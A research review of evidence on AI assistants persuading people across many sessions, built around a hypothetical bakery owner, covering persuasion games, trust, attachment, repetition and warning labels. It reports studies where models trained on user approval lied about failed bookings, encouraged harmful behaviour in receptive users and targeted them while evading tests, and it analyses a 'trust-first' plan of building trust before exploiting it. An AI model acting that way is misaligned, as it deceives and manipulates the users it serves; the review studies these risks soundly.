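The first target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. In later experiments the targets were people, who first acted on values the researchers gave them and then on their own values. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded.

| Target | o3, hidden | Human persuaders, hidden | o3, revealed | Human persuaders, revealed |
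|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden version, o3 did no better than chance against the program. It disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per game, while human persuaders asked more questions and disclosed only 2.5. When o3 tried to persuade people who were acting on their own values, it asked even fewer questions, about 0.6 per game, and still won 43% of the time. People volunteer information that the program did not, and a new way of framing the issue can persuade them.

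The o3 results in the last row come from only 23 and 18 games. In the hidden version, o3's lead over human persuaders could be due to chance with both kinds of human target. Moore, Cooper and colleagues also acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the program for other reasons, such as trouble keeping track of the facts, and newer models may do better.

The gap between the hidden and revealed versions matters most for long-term persuasion. With a new user, a model is in a position like the hidden version, but persistent memory moves it towards the revealed one. By week eight the bakery owner has told her assistant a good deal about what she knows and values, mostly without being asked. A model that is bad at drawing out this information could still exploit it once it is in the model's notes. The experiment doesn't show whether o3 would give up a gain today for a larger one next month,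 because each game was a single conversation.

### Training persuaders on simulated resistance

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to look for the reason someone resists. They built PersuArena, in which the model talks to simulated users who resist for one of four hidden reasons: a firm belief, a threat to their identity, dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. Pressure makes these users resist more. If the model uses the same strategy more than twice without progress, the users are supposed to become permanently immune to it.

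In one scenario, a hospital executive has to persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped pioneer. Her best argument is that the hospital could lose an important accreditation, but any hint of an administrative motive makes him more resistant.

The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios. The best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5, managed 25.8%, although Liu and colleagues didn't include the most capable models of the time. What they rewarded in training made a large difference:

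| Reward during training | Full agreement |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 24.2% |
| Final decision and overall quality of strategy | 35.8% |
| Change in the simulated user's attitude after each message only | 19.2% |
| All of these | 52.5% |

When training rewarded only the change after each message, simulated users became more receptive but often didn't fully agree. Scoring the bakery owner's sessions separately has a similar problem. Rewarding only the final result also worked poorly, because it gave little information about which messages had helped. That problem would be much worse over eight weeks, when one final score might have to cover hundreds of messages.

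About 80% of the trained model's opening messages asked about the other person's concerns, and proposals and requests for commitment came later. Liu and colleagues say that the model acquired this order without explicit instruction, but the prompt they gave every persuader said to ask about concerns before arguing. Training may therefore have taught the model to follow that advice rather than discover a strategy.

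The untrained version of the same model made simulated users feel better understood but no more open to the proposal. This is a reason for caution about the trust-first plan, which works only if goodwill makes later arguments more persuasive. The bakery owner may like her assistant more every week without becoming any easier to persuade about wages.

The conversations lasted at most ten exchanges, and no people took part. Success also ranged from 45% to 75% depending on which model played the user. Moore, Goodman and colleagues found with PersuasionTrace that simulated users can respond to quite different things from real users.

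Repetition is another obstacle to a long plan. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models try to convince one another of false statements, and the persuaders mostly repeated themselves. Training the models on which strategies had succeeded led three of them to use a wider range. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), stronger models kept improving their scores during debates while weaker ones levelled off, but the debates lasted only six exchanges, far short of eight weeks.

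### Learning from past sessions

The closest research to a system that persuades the same person over many sessions concerns car insurance. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) simulates 60 customers who renew their policies every year from 2015 to 2025. Between conversations, a customer may have an accident or a change of income, which alters how they negotiate. The persuader's memory covers earlier conversations, the customer's state of mind, past concessions, and which strategies worked and why. The system scored 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 for persuasive appeal with two different underlying models, higher than the other memory systems tested.

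The system learns from the past rather than planning ahead. To build its library of lessons, it generates three possible replies at each turn, and a separate judge picks the best. Neither step evaluates whether a weaker sales pitch this year would make next year's renewal easier. Such a system could still become more persuasive with every session, which may be all a company needs. For example, an insurer that learns which customers respond to discounts can use that knowledge without giving up a sale.

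### How a plan could arise without anyone designing it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. The models learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, since the users couldn't see the errors. In therapy-like conversations, the models learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour in users who approved of the encouragement.

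Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to identify them from details in their descriptions and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not detect a problem. Using another model to remove bad examples from the training data helped in some cases, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about a failed booking to talking users out of booking.

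These experiments show that training can produce manipulation without a malicious developer. They don't show a system following a plan across sessions, because the conversations lasted one or two steps. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their results don't establish that.

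Carroll and colleagues explain why longer scoring periods could matter, using the example of a recommender system that can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them at first. The first one scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. The running total is −100, then 0, then +100, so a system scored on three or more recommendations does best by converting him. They also prove, for simple cases, that if the average score after changing a user's preferences is higher than the best average without changing them, a long enough scoring period makes the change worthwhile.

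Scoring each step separately doesn't solve the problem. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces trust later, so scoring over a short period encourages it, while scoring over a longer one can discourage it. Similarly, if the bakery owner notices the slant and stops using the assistant, its score over the whole relationship will fall, but its score for the session in which it persuaded her won't. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or was so restrictive that doing nothing was often the best action.

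Since then, research on recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see, has moved further towards long-term goals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks for behaviour that predicts whether people will come back, so that training can reward it. Users returned about two hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones, but this is a correlation, and keener users probably both stay longer and return sooner. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that predicts from a user's history how they will respond to an item. This is close to the decision problem above, except that the reward is engagement rather than a change of opinion.

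Training an assistant to bring people back would encourage it to build trust, even if it never argued for anything. If its developer also rewarded sales, training could favour both halves of the trust-first plan, building trust and then using it to sell, without anyone planning it. Whether this would happen depends on how the developer combines the scores for return visits and sales, and over what period.

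### Has a deployed assistant done this?

None of this research shows a deployed assistant pursuing a persuasive plan across sessions. It also provides little evidence about whether any do, because the experiments used simulated users or single conversations. Kalla's eight-week field experiment did involve real people, but its chatbot only had to argue whenever one policy came up, which doesn't require holding back in one session to be more persuasive in a later one.

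A plan would be hard to recognise from conversations alone. Three weeks of good help with tax returns look the same whether the assistant is building trust for a later argument or only helping with taxes. Researchers could instead vary how many sessions the system expects to have. In the example above, a planner with three sessions left would argue about wages in all of them, while one with eight would avoid the subject for the first three. A system without a plan would have no reason to behave differently in the first week when it expects more sessions.

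This test would work best on a system whose instructions include a persuasive goal. If the behaviour came from training instead, the assistant might not adjust when researchers changed the number of sessions. Researchers would then need to compare versions trained with shorter and longer scoring periods, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial assistant.

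## How trust in an AI system changes with use

The trust-first plan would work only if the bakery owner's trust grew with use and greater trust made an argument about wages more effective. The evidence on how people's feelings towards a chatbot change over weeks is much better than the evidence on how those feelings affect persuasion.

### Trust, reliance and attachment

In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed that people judge three things when they decide whether to trust someone:

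- *Ability*: is this person competent at the task?
- *Goodwill*: does this person care about my interests?
- *Honesty*: does this person tell the truth and keep to principles I accept?

Their model was about people in organisations, but it also helps explain trust in AI assistants. For example, when an assistant gets the bakery owner's tax return right, that is evidence of its ability but not of its honesty.

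*Reliance* means acting on a system's advice, which people can do without thinking highly of the system. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that participants who said they knew more about AI tended to rate an assistant as less competent but were more likely to follow its advice. *Attachment* means wanting the relationship itself, and someone can miss a chatbot without believing what it says about subjects such as tax.

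### How one bad session can undo several good ones

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He had asked people how much various news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers, and bad news had much larger effects than good news. One of his explanations was that bad events are easier to notice, since an accident happens on a particular day and years of safe operation rarely make the news.

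Suppose the bakery owner's trust runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A good session closes 10% of the gap to full trust, and a bad one removes 40% of the trust she has. These numbers are invented, but they show what such an asymmetry would do:

| Stage | Trust |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 |
| After five good sessions | 0.70 |
| After one bad session | 0.42 |
| After six more good sessions | 0.69 |
| After a seventh | 0.72 |

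One bad session costs her more trust than the five good ones built, and it takes seven to recover.

The same rules give the level at which trust settles in the long run. If a share *p* of sessions goes badly, gains and losses balance on average when

0.1 × (1 − p) × (1 − T) = 0.4 × p × T

which gives T = (1 − p) / (1 + 3p). Trust settles around 0.50 if one session in five goes badly, and around 0.69 if one in ten does.

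But the owner reacts only to the mistakes she notices. If the assistant gives her bad advice in one session in five and she catches half of it, her trust settles around 0.69, the same level as if it gave bad advice in one session in ten and she caught all of it.

### What happens when the assistant is wrong

People may notice very few of an AI system's mistakes unless someone points them out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants then discussed five of them with a language model, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how far people would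 still follow the model.

In a preliminary test, students got 47% of the questions right, about what they would have got by guessing, so participants had little chance of catching the model's errors by themselves.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the always-right model and 48% for the always-wrong one. Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive in that case.

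People relied heavily on the model from the start, rather than coming to trust it gradually, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. This resembles Slovic's asymmetry, the principle that trust is easier to lose than to gain, but a simpler explanation is that trust had little room to rise because it started near its maximum.

Under the invented numbers above, replacing two of four good conversations with bad ones lowers trust about twice as much as then replacing the other two. The first experiment, which gave feedback, allows a rough test of this pattern. People's confidence moved 14.0 points further towards the model's answer after a perfect record than after a mixed one, and 11.4 points further after a mixed record than after a wholly bad one. These two differences look more even than those in the illustration, but each group had only about 40 people and the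 11.4-point difference could be due to chance, so the experiment can't distinguish a strong asymmetry from none.

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people lost confidence in a forecasting algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People may trust chatbots more readily than earlier algorithms. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record raised trust in the models more than trust in the humans. One possible reason is that a chatbot can explain its answer. Conversations were substantially more persuasive than a one-line message that only stated which answer was correct.

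None of this tests how trust recovers. The five conversations took place in one sitting, so the seven sessions in the illustration are still a guess about how long the bakery owner would take to forgive a serious mistake.

She also gets feedback on some subjects and not on others. She finds out the same day whether the oven works, and eventually whether the tax office accepts her return. She will probably never find out whether the assistant was right about what a higher minimum wage does to employment. She could come to trust the assistant for good reasons on one subject and then trust it equally on another where she gets no feedback. The experiment did not test whether trust carries over in this way, because all its questions were of a similar kind.

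### Attachment over a month

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers changed the chatbot's personality with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations. The settings ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to one that joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and revealed more about itself over time. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations.

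The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month.

| Outcome, on a 0–100 scale | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Reliance | +2.7 points |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |
| Helpfulness of the chatbot | +0.2 points (could be chance) |

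Relationship-seeking made people more attached to the chatbot without making it seem more useful. The reliance score also partly measures attachment, because it combines acting on the chatbot's advice with wishing to talk to it between sessions.

Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Across all versions, people felt less understood each week but sadder when the week's conversations ended. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, so it may partly be a reaction to losing the chatbot at the end of the study. At the end, 44% of those who had used the chatbot for a month chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it, about twice the rate among people who had talked to it only once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of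 them, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

Attachment to the chatbot was highest at a moderate warmth setting and lower at the strongest one. Memory had little effect on attachment, although people noticed it. They rated the chatbot's recall of earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without.

People can also grow closer to a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots kept no memory between sessions.

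People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks, and the increase was steeper than among those who used the neutral one. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

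The finding that human interaction feels more effortful comes from a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. The effect was small (0.18 SD among 592 people). The experiment measured expectations after a single conversation, so it does not show that human interaction comes to feel more and more effortful over weeks.

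The size of these effects also depends on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. Language models tend towards sycophancy, so the researchers used a second step to remove affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that researchers should compare sycophantic AI with whatever it replaces. The difference would probably be smaller for someone who would otherwise have asked an ordinary, mildly sycophantic assistant.

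Participants felt less understood over time in the British trial and more understood in the American one. The trials used different models, topics and questions, and half of the British participants were debating policy rather than discussing their own lives. So attachment follows no standard curve, and the bakery owner's could grow or fade depending on what she uses the assistant for.

### Heavy use and dependence

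Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. Participants used it for about five minutes a day. Those who used it for longer were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, and those who trusted it more were also more dependent.

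The trial did not assign how long people talked or how much they trusted the chatbot, so neither link shows cause and effect. Loneliness may lead people to talk longer, and dependence may increase trust. Participants were slightly less lonely overall after the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so either the season or ChatGPT could explain the change.

Fang and colleagues found that voice users were less dependent than text users once they adjusted for time spent, but this result is hard to interpret. The voices made people talk longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the more expressive voice compared with 4.4 by text. Because voice changed how long people spent, adjusting for that time can remove part of the effect of voice or compare people who were not alike to begin with.

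Among heavy users, dependence was higher for those assigned impersonal topics than for those who could choose freely. This is another correlation with time spent, but it suggests that attachment may not be limited to people with AI companions. A business owner who uses an assistant for rotas and invoices could also become attached.

In interviews reported in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions said the companion was always available, took little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening someone else. These advantages may help explain why people keep using companions. The participants gradually brought the companion into more of their everyday activities. An ordinary assistant is also always available and takes little effort, and each new use creates another opportunity to influence the person.

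### Does trust make people easier to persuade?

Trust was correlated with reported opinion change in Talk2AI, but either could have caused the other. To test whether trust increases persuasion, researchers need to raise trust in a randomly chosen group of participants and measure persuasion afterwards.

Jones and colleagues randomly assigned the model's record and found that, with feedback, it persuaded people 46 percentage points more often when its record was perfect than when it was wholly bad. A good record helped one-line messages about as much as it helped conversations, so people may simply learn that a source is usually right, without needing a relationship with it.

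The experiment is good evidence that people's judgment of a model's ability affects how much it persuades them on questions with a correct answer, but it is weaker evidence for the trust-first plan. Because people relied on the model from the start, the experiment mainly shows that a bad record destroys persuasive power. It provides much less evidence that a good record creates it. If new users already trust an assistant nearly as much as they ever will, single-conversation experiments capture most of the effect of trust, and three weeks of help with tax returns would add little.

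Yazan and colleagues tried to raise trust in an AI assistant by changing its style. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional city in which experts recommended a budget for the risks of a flood barrier. The assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It used the same arguments with everyone, but with some people it added praise and emojis, and with others it explained the arguments in terms of their job, studies or hobbies.

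Neither change detectably raised trust. Each change alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, measured on a 0–100 scale of confidence in the experts, but the two together left it about as persuasive as the plain version. In every group, including the one that used the plain version, more than half of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

Participants who rated the assistant as more competent moved further from the experts, while those who felt more emotional trust in it moved less. Both links are correlations, since the researchers measured trust after the decision. Because the warm style did not raise trust, the experiment can't show what higher trust would have done. A few emojis in one survey are also a poor test of the effects of two months of friendly help.

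People may be easier to persuade if they get acquainted with an AI system first. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki, 2025) tested an icebreaker chat before a persuasive conversation that included a second AI agent. Participants' opinions moved most when they had the icebreaker and then saw the second agent accept the argument. This suggests that rapport may help, but the icebreaker was combined with social pressure and came before only one conversation.

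None of these experiments raised people's trust over several weeks and then measured how far an argument changed their political opinions. The month-long British trial could allow a similar test for attachment. Each week, participants talked with the chatbot about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Those in the policy group also rated their support for the chatbot's position before and after each conversation. Kirk and colleagues left the results on influence for a separate manuscript. If the relationship-seeking chatbot's persuasive advantage grew between week one and week four, that would support the idea that attachment makes people easier to persuade.

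Even then, attachment might not be the cause, because the steering vector also made the model more sycophantic. On a standard test, sycophancy rose from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers tried to 89% at the warmest. The settings used in the trial were all less extreme, but the chatbots that sought relationships probably still agreed with people more.

Trust that an AI system gains by agreeing with someone may be hard to use to persuade them. In the American trial, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were more willing to act on its advice, but much of that advice supported what they already thought. If the bakery owner likes her assistant because it takes her side, she may like it less once it argues for a higher minimum wage. It could still flatter her while disagreeing. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion,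 although this too was a correlation.

### The assistant as a witness

In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin and colleagues examine a more gradual influence on belief. They start from clinicians' reports of delusions that appear closely linked to long conversations with language models, and from the larger number of users who report milder shifts in conviction. One hypothesis is that a system's memory, warmth and agreement together lead users to increasingly trust it as a witness, because it seems to know what happened, to be on their side and to have reached the same view.

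The danger is that the user mistakes an echo for confirmation. Suppose the bakery owner suspects that a competitor is deliberately poaching her staff and thinks the chance is 50%. A friend with separate knowledge, who would say yes 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were not, agrees with her. The odds change by a factor of 80/20, or four:

1:1 × 4 = 4:1, or 80%

Suppose a user is 50% sure of a claim, and an assistant agrees with her in three separate sessions. If it would have agreed whether or not she was right, its agreement is no evidence and she should stay at 50%. But she might treat the three answers like agreement from three friends with independent knowledge, each four times as likely to agree if she is right as if she is wrong. The odds would then rise to 4³ = 64:1, and she would become more than 98% sure. All three answers may come from one note of what she told the assistant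 in week two. Memory makes this mistake easier, especially when the notes keep a user's claim and drop the context that corrected it, as Bensal and colleagues found.

The hypothesis is plausible but largely untested. Case reports can't show whether long conversations caused a delusion or whether people who were becoming ill talked to chatbots more. The trials only partly support the hypothesis. In the British trial, memory made the chatbot seem about 3 points more like a friend and 4.5 points more conscious, on 0–100 scales, but mostly left attachment unchanged. In the American one, three weeks with a chatbot that agreed with them made people feel understood, but no more certain of their views than a neutral chatbot did. But those chatbots had no memory, so they could not remind people of their earlier statements.

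## How users resist persuasion and how long resistance lasts

Even someone who trusts an assistant can resist it. Suppose the bakery owner's assistant brings up higher wages for the third time this month. She could respond in several ways:

| Form of resistance | What triggers it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing back | A claim she thinks she can answer | She finds new reasons for her own view |
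| *Reactance*, the urge to reject a message that feels like pressure | Pushy wording, such as "you have to accept" | She rejects the claim even if it is right |
| Recognising a persuasion attempt | A pattern, such as wages coming up again | She asks why the assistant keeps mentioning them |
| Doubting the source | A mistake or a sign of bias | She gives all its claims less weight |
| Losing interest | Repetition, or a subject that doesn't matter to her | She stops taking in the arguments |
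| Leaving | Annoyance, or a better alternative | Later sessions can't persuade her |

### Why people argue less with an AI

Arguing back protects an opinion because people have to think of reasons for it. In Tomaino's experiments, participants who thought they were talking to an AI openly disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In his pilot studies, people rated an AI as less open to persuasion than a person, sometimes because they thought it couldn't hold an opinion.

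If people don't argue with an AI because they believe it can't be persuaded, changing that belief should restore their resistance. Tomaino told some participants that the AI could be persuaded and explicitly told others to try to persuade their partner. Both groups argued more, and the AI's persuasive advantage over a supposedly human partner shrank. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message they couldn't answer.

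Other evidence is mixed. In a debate experiment described in Reason, people agreed more with their opponent when they believed it was an AI. The researchers suggest that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But participants had to guess whether their opponent was an AI, and some may have guessed that it was because it argued so well.

In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), 200 people discussed civil policies in Hebrew and changed their opinions about as much with a language model as with a person. An experiment of that size could easily miss a modest difference. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI. Tomaino's effect may therefore matter most for questions of taste or opinion, where people rely mostly on reasons they think up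 themselves.

### Recognising the attempt, and reacting against it

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, describe how people learn from experience what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and how this knowledge helps them cope with persuasion. A shopper who knows why a website displays "only two left" may ignore the message and think less of the shop. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, note that the idea has since spread from consumer psychology to advertising and many other fields.

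Users can mount this defence against open persuasion, but not against stealth persuasion they haven't noticed. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign had contacted them about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or to persuade, and whether it used a human or an AI chatbot.

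In both countries, people found openly persuasive contact less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom. They also expected less good to come of it, trusted the organisation less and were more inclined to avoid future campaigns. They judged contact by AI more harshly than contact by a human on all five measures. However, AI did not detectably lower their stated willingness to take part in the conversation, and persuasive intent lowered it only in the United Kingdom. People may therefore disapprove of a persuasive chatbot and still talk to it, although participants judged a description of the contact and might react differently to a real message.

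Users can think less of an AI assistant that disagrees with them without changing their minds. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports an experiment at the University of Michigan in which 482 American adults considered a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. When an AI challenged their reasoning, their confidence in their choice did not fall significantly, but they saw the AI as more machine-like and were less interested in using it for such conversations again.

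Losing a user matters more over months than in a single session. If an argument about wages makes the bakery owner switch to a competitor's assistant, the first one loses every later chance to persuade her. However, the Michigan experiment measured only what people said they would do, and many real users would tolerate some disagreement from an assistant that does their paperwork.

### How repetition helps and then hurts

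*Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (Cacioppo and Petty, 1979) reports the classic experiments on repeated persuasion. Students heard the same message one, three or five times in succession. According to *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a summary of the research, 193 students heard an argument for more university funding. Some were told that the extra funding would require a tuition increase of $70 a quarter. The students then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale and had three minutes to list what they had thought while listening.

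Students agreed more after hearing the message three times than after hearing it once, but agreement was lower again after five times. Counterarguments fell and then rose, while irrelevant thoughts increased throughout. The number of arguments students could recall was almost unrelated to how much they agreed.

Cacioppo and Petty concluded that repetition affects persuasion through the thoughts it prompts. A second or third hearing gives people time to see the merits of a good argument. After that, they get bored or feel pressured and start looking for faults.

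An assistant would be wrong to infer that it should mention wages in exactly three sessions, because the students heard identical recordings minutes apart. The bakery owner would hear about wages every few days or weeks, and the assistant could use a different example each time. Schuman (1990) observed that repeating one advertisement works at first and then loses its effect, but that researchers had rarely examined the effect of varying it. New examples might delay boredom, but they wouldn't necessarily stop the owner wondering why the subject keeps coming up.

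Repetition can also make people more or less careful. *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing* (Claypool, Mackie and colleagues, 2004) compared strong arguments with weak ones. When a topic mattered to people personally, repetition widened the gap in persuasiveness between the two, which suggests that people were examining the arguments more closely. When the topic didn't matter to them, repetition narrowed the gap. The bakery owner pays wages every month, so repetition might make her more critical of weak arguments than of strong ones, while a user with no stake in the question might accept the weak ones more readily.

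### Labels, announcements and warnings

Knowing that an AI wrote a message does not necessarily make people resist it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model had written it, another that a human policy expert had, and a third was told nothing about the author.

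The political messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. Labelling them as AI-written changed this effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), even though 94.6% of those who saw the label believed it. Older people, however, responded less to a message labelled as AI-written than to one labelled as human-written. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, points out that the messages were deliberately factual and logical, which may have made doubts about their author matter less.

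Some earlier experiments did find that labeling a message as AI-written counted against it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people rated arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. But people's ratings of a message rarely match how much it changes their opinions.

Participants in Gallegos and colleagues' study also couldn't reply to the message, and Tomaino found that an AI had no advantage over a supposed human in that situation. In a conversation, labeling the AI could even make it more persuasive, because someone who learns that their partner is an AI may stop arguing.

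People need not think an AI is neutral to be persuaded by it. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs in *Just the Facts*, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale. The reduction was 9.1 points when the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and 11.9 when they presented the conversation as a debate. Neither result differed detectably from the standard one. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard conversation's effect, so it can't rule out that the announcement cut persuasion by a quarter.

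In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across 3,208 people, the warning reduced opinion change by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference.

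The 48% figure may be too high as a general estimate. The combined reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average change of 8.4 points without a warning. The two calculations probably differ because they weight the experiments differently. It is safer to say that warnings reduced the change by between a quarter and a half.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested a more pointed message on 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics. Before a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, some read that its training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version, which added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, cut persuasion by 28%. A milder version without the photograph cut it by 23%.

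The table gives all four results as percentages of the effect without the notice. The first two rows are approximate because their calculation leaves out the uncertainty in that effect.

| What people learned | Source | Change in persuasion | Confidence or credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote this | Gallegos and colleagues | +1% | −18% to +20% |
| The AI will try to change your mind | *Just the Facts* | −16% | −56% to +23% |
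| AI can be told to persuade and may select its evidence | Orchinik and Rand | −48% | −59% to −37% |
| This AI is biased against your party | DiGiuseppe and Robison | −28% | −40% to −16% |

The most likely reason for the difference is that a label identifies the author but doesn't give readers a reason to doubt the message. A persuasive aim is also a weak reason for doubt, since a doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking is trying to persuade but is still right. But if an assistant presents only the evidence that supports its position, even true statements about wages are a poor guide to the evidence as a whole.

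This explanation fits another result in *Just the Facts*. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. If facts account for most of the persuasion, a notice should matter mainly when it makes people doubt the facts. But the experiments used different topics, models and formats, so the explanation remains unconfirmed. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning each person one of the four notices and having everyone talk to the same chatbot about the same subject.

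In the transcripts from DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, participants wrote more and argued more in response to the strongest message. They did not lose interest or dismiss the chatbot. Tomaino found this behaviour missing when people talked to an AI. However, the transcripts can't show how much of the lost persuasion came from the extra arguing.

### Does a warning still work in week eight?

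All four experiments measured the effect of a notice within a single sitting. A warning's effect could fade in two ways, and researchers would need a different measurement to detect each.

A warning about persuasion might stop protecting people in later conversations. Suppose a warning halves the effect of an argument at first, and this protection halves every four weeks. Over eight weekly sessions, the warning would block about 29% of the persuasion, compared with 50% if it never faded. Repeating it before the fifth session would raise the figure to about 39%. The rate of fading is invented, and users might start to click past a warning that appears before every session.

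The other possibility is that the warning's benefit disappears after the conversation ends. An unreliable source usually persuades less at first, but people may later remember a claim and forget where it came from. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues describe a *relative sleeper effect*, in which the gap in persuasiveness between credible and less credible sources closes with time. If this happens with AI, warned and unwarned users could hold similar opinions a month later. In a 2004 meta-analysis, the psychologists Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín found that sleeper effects were stronger when people learned about the source's weakness after the message. This favours warning users before the conversation over telling them at the end.

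The closest measurements over time come from studies of *inoculation* against misinformation, which shows people a misleading technique, often in a weakened example, so that they recognise it later. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported in 2021 that the benefit of an inoculation game lasted at least three months when they tested people regularly, but faded within about two months when they didn't. The tests seem to have acted as reminders. In 2025 Maertens and colleagues found that boosters designed to refresh memory of the lesson helped the protection last.

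Boosters might therefore help people resist persuasive assistants too, but this is an inference, because the inoculation experiments mostly asked people to judge short posts or headlines. Unlike a post or headline, an assistant adapts to objections, and the bakery owner has good reasons to trust it on other subjects.

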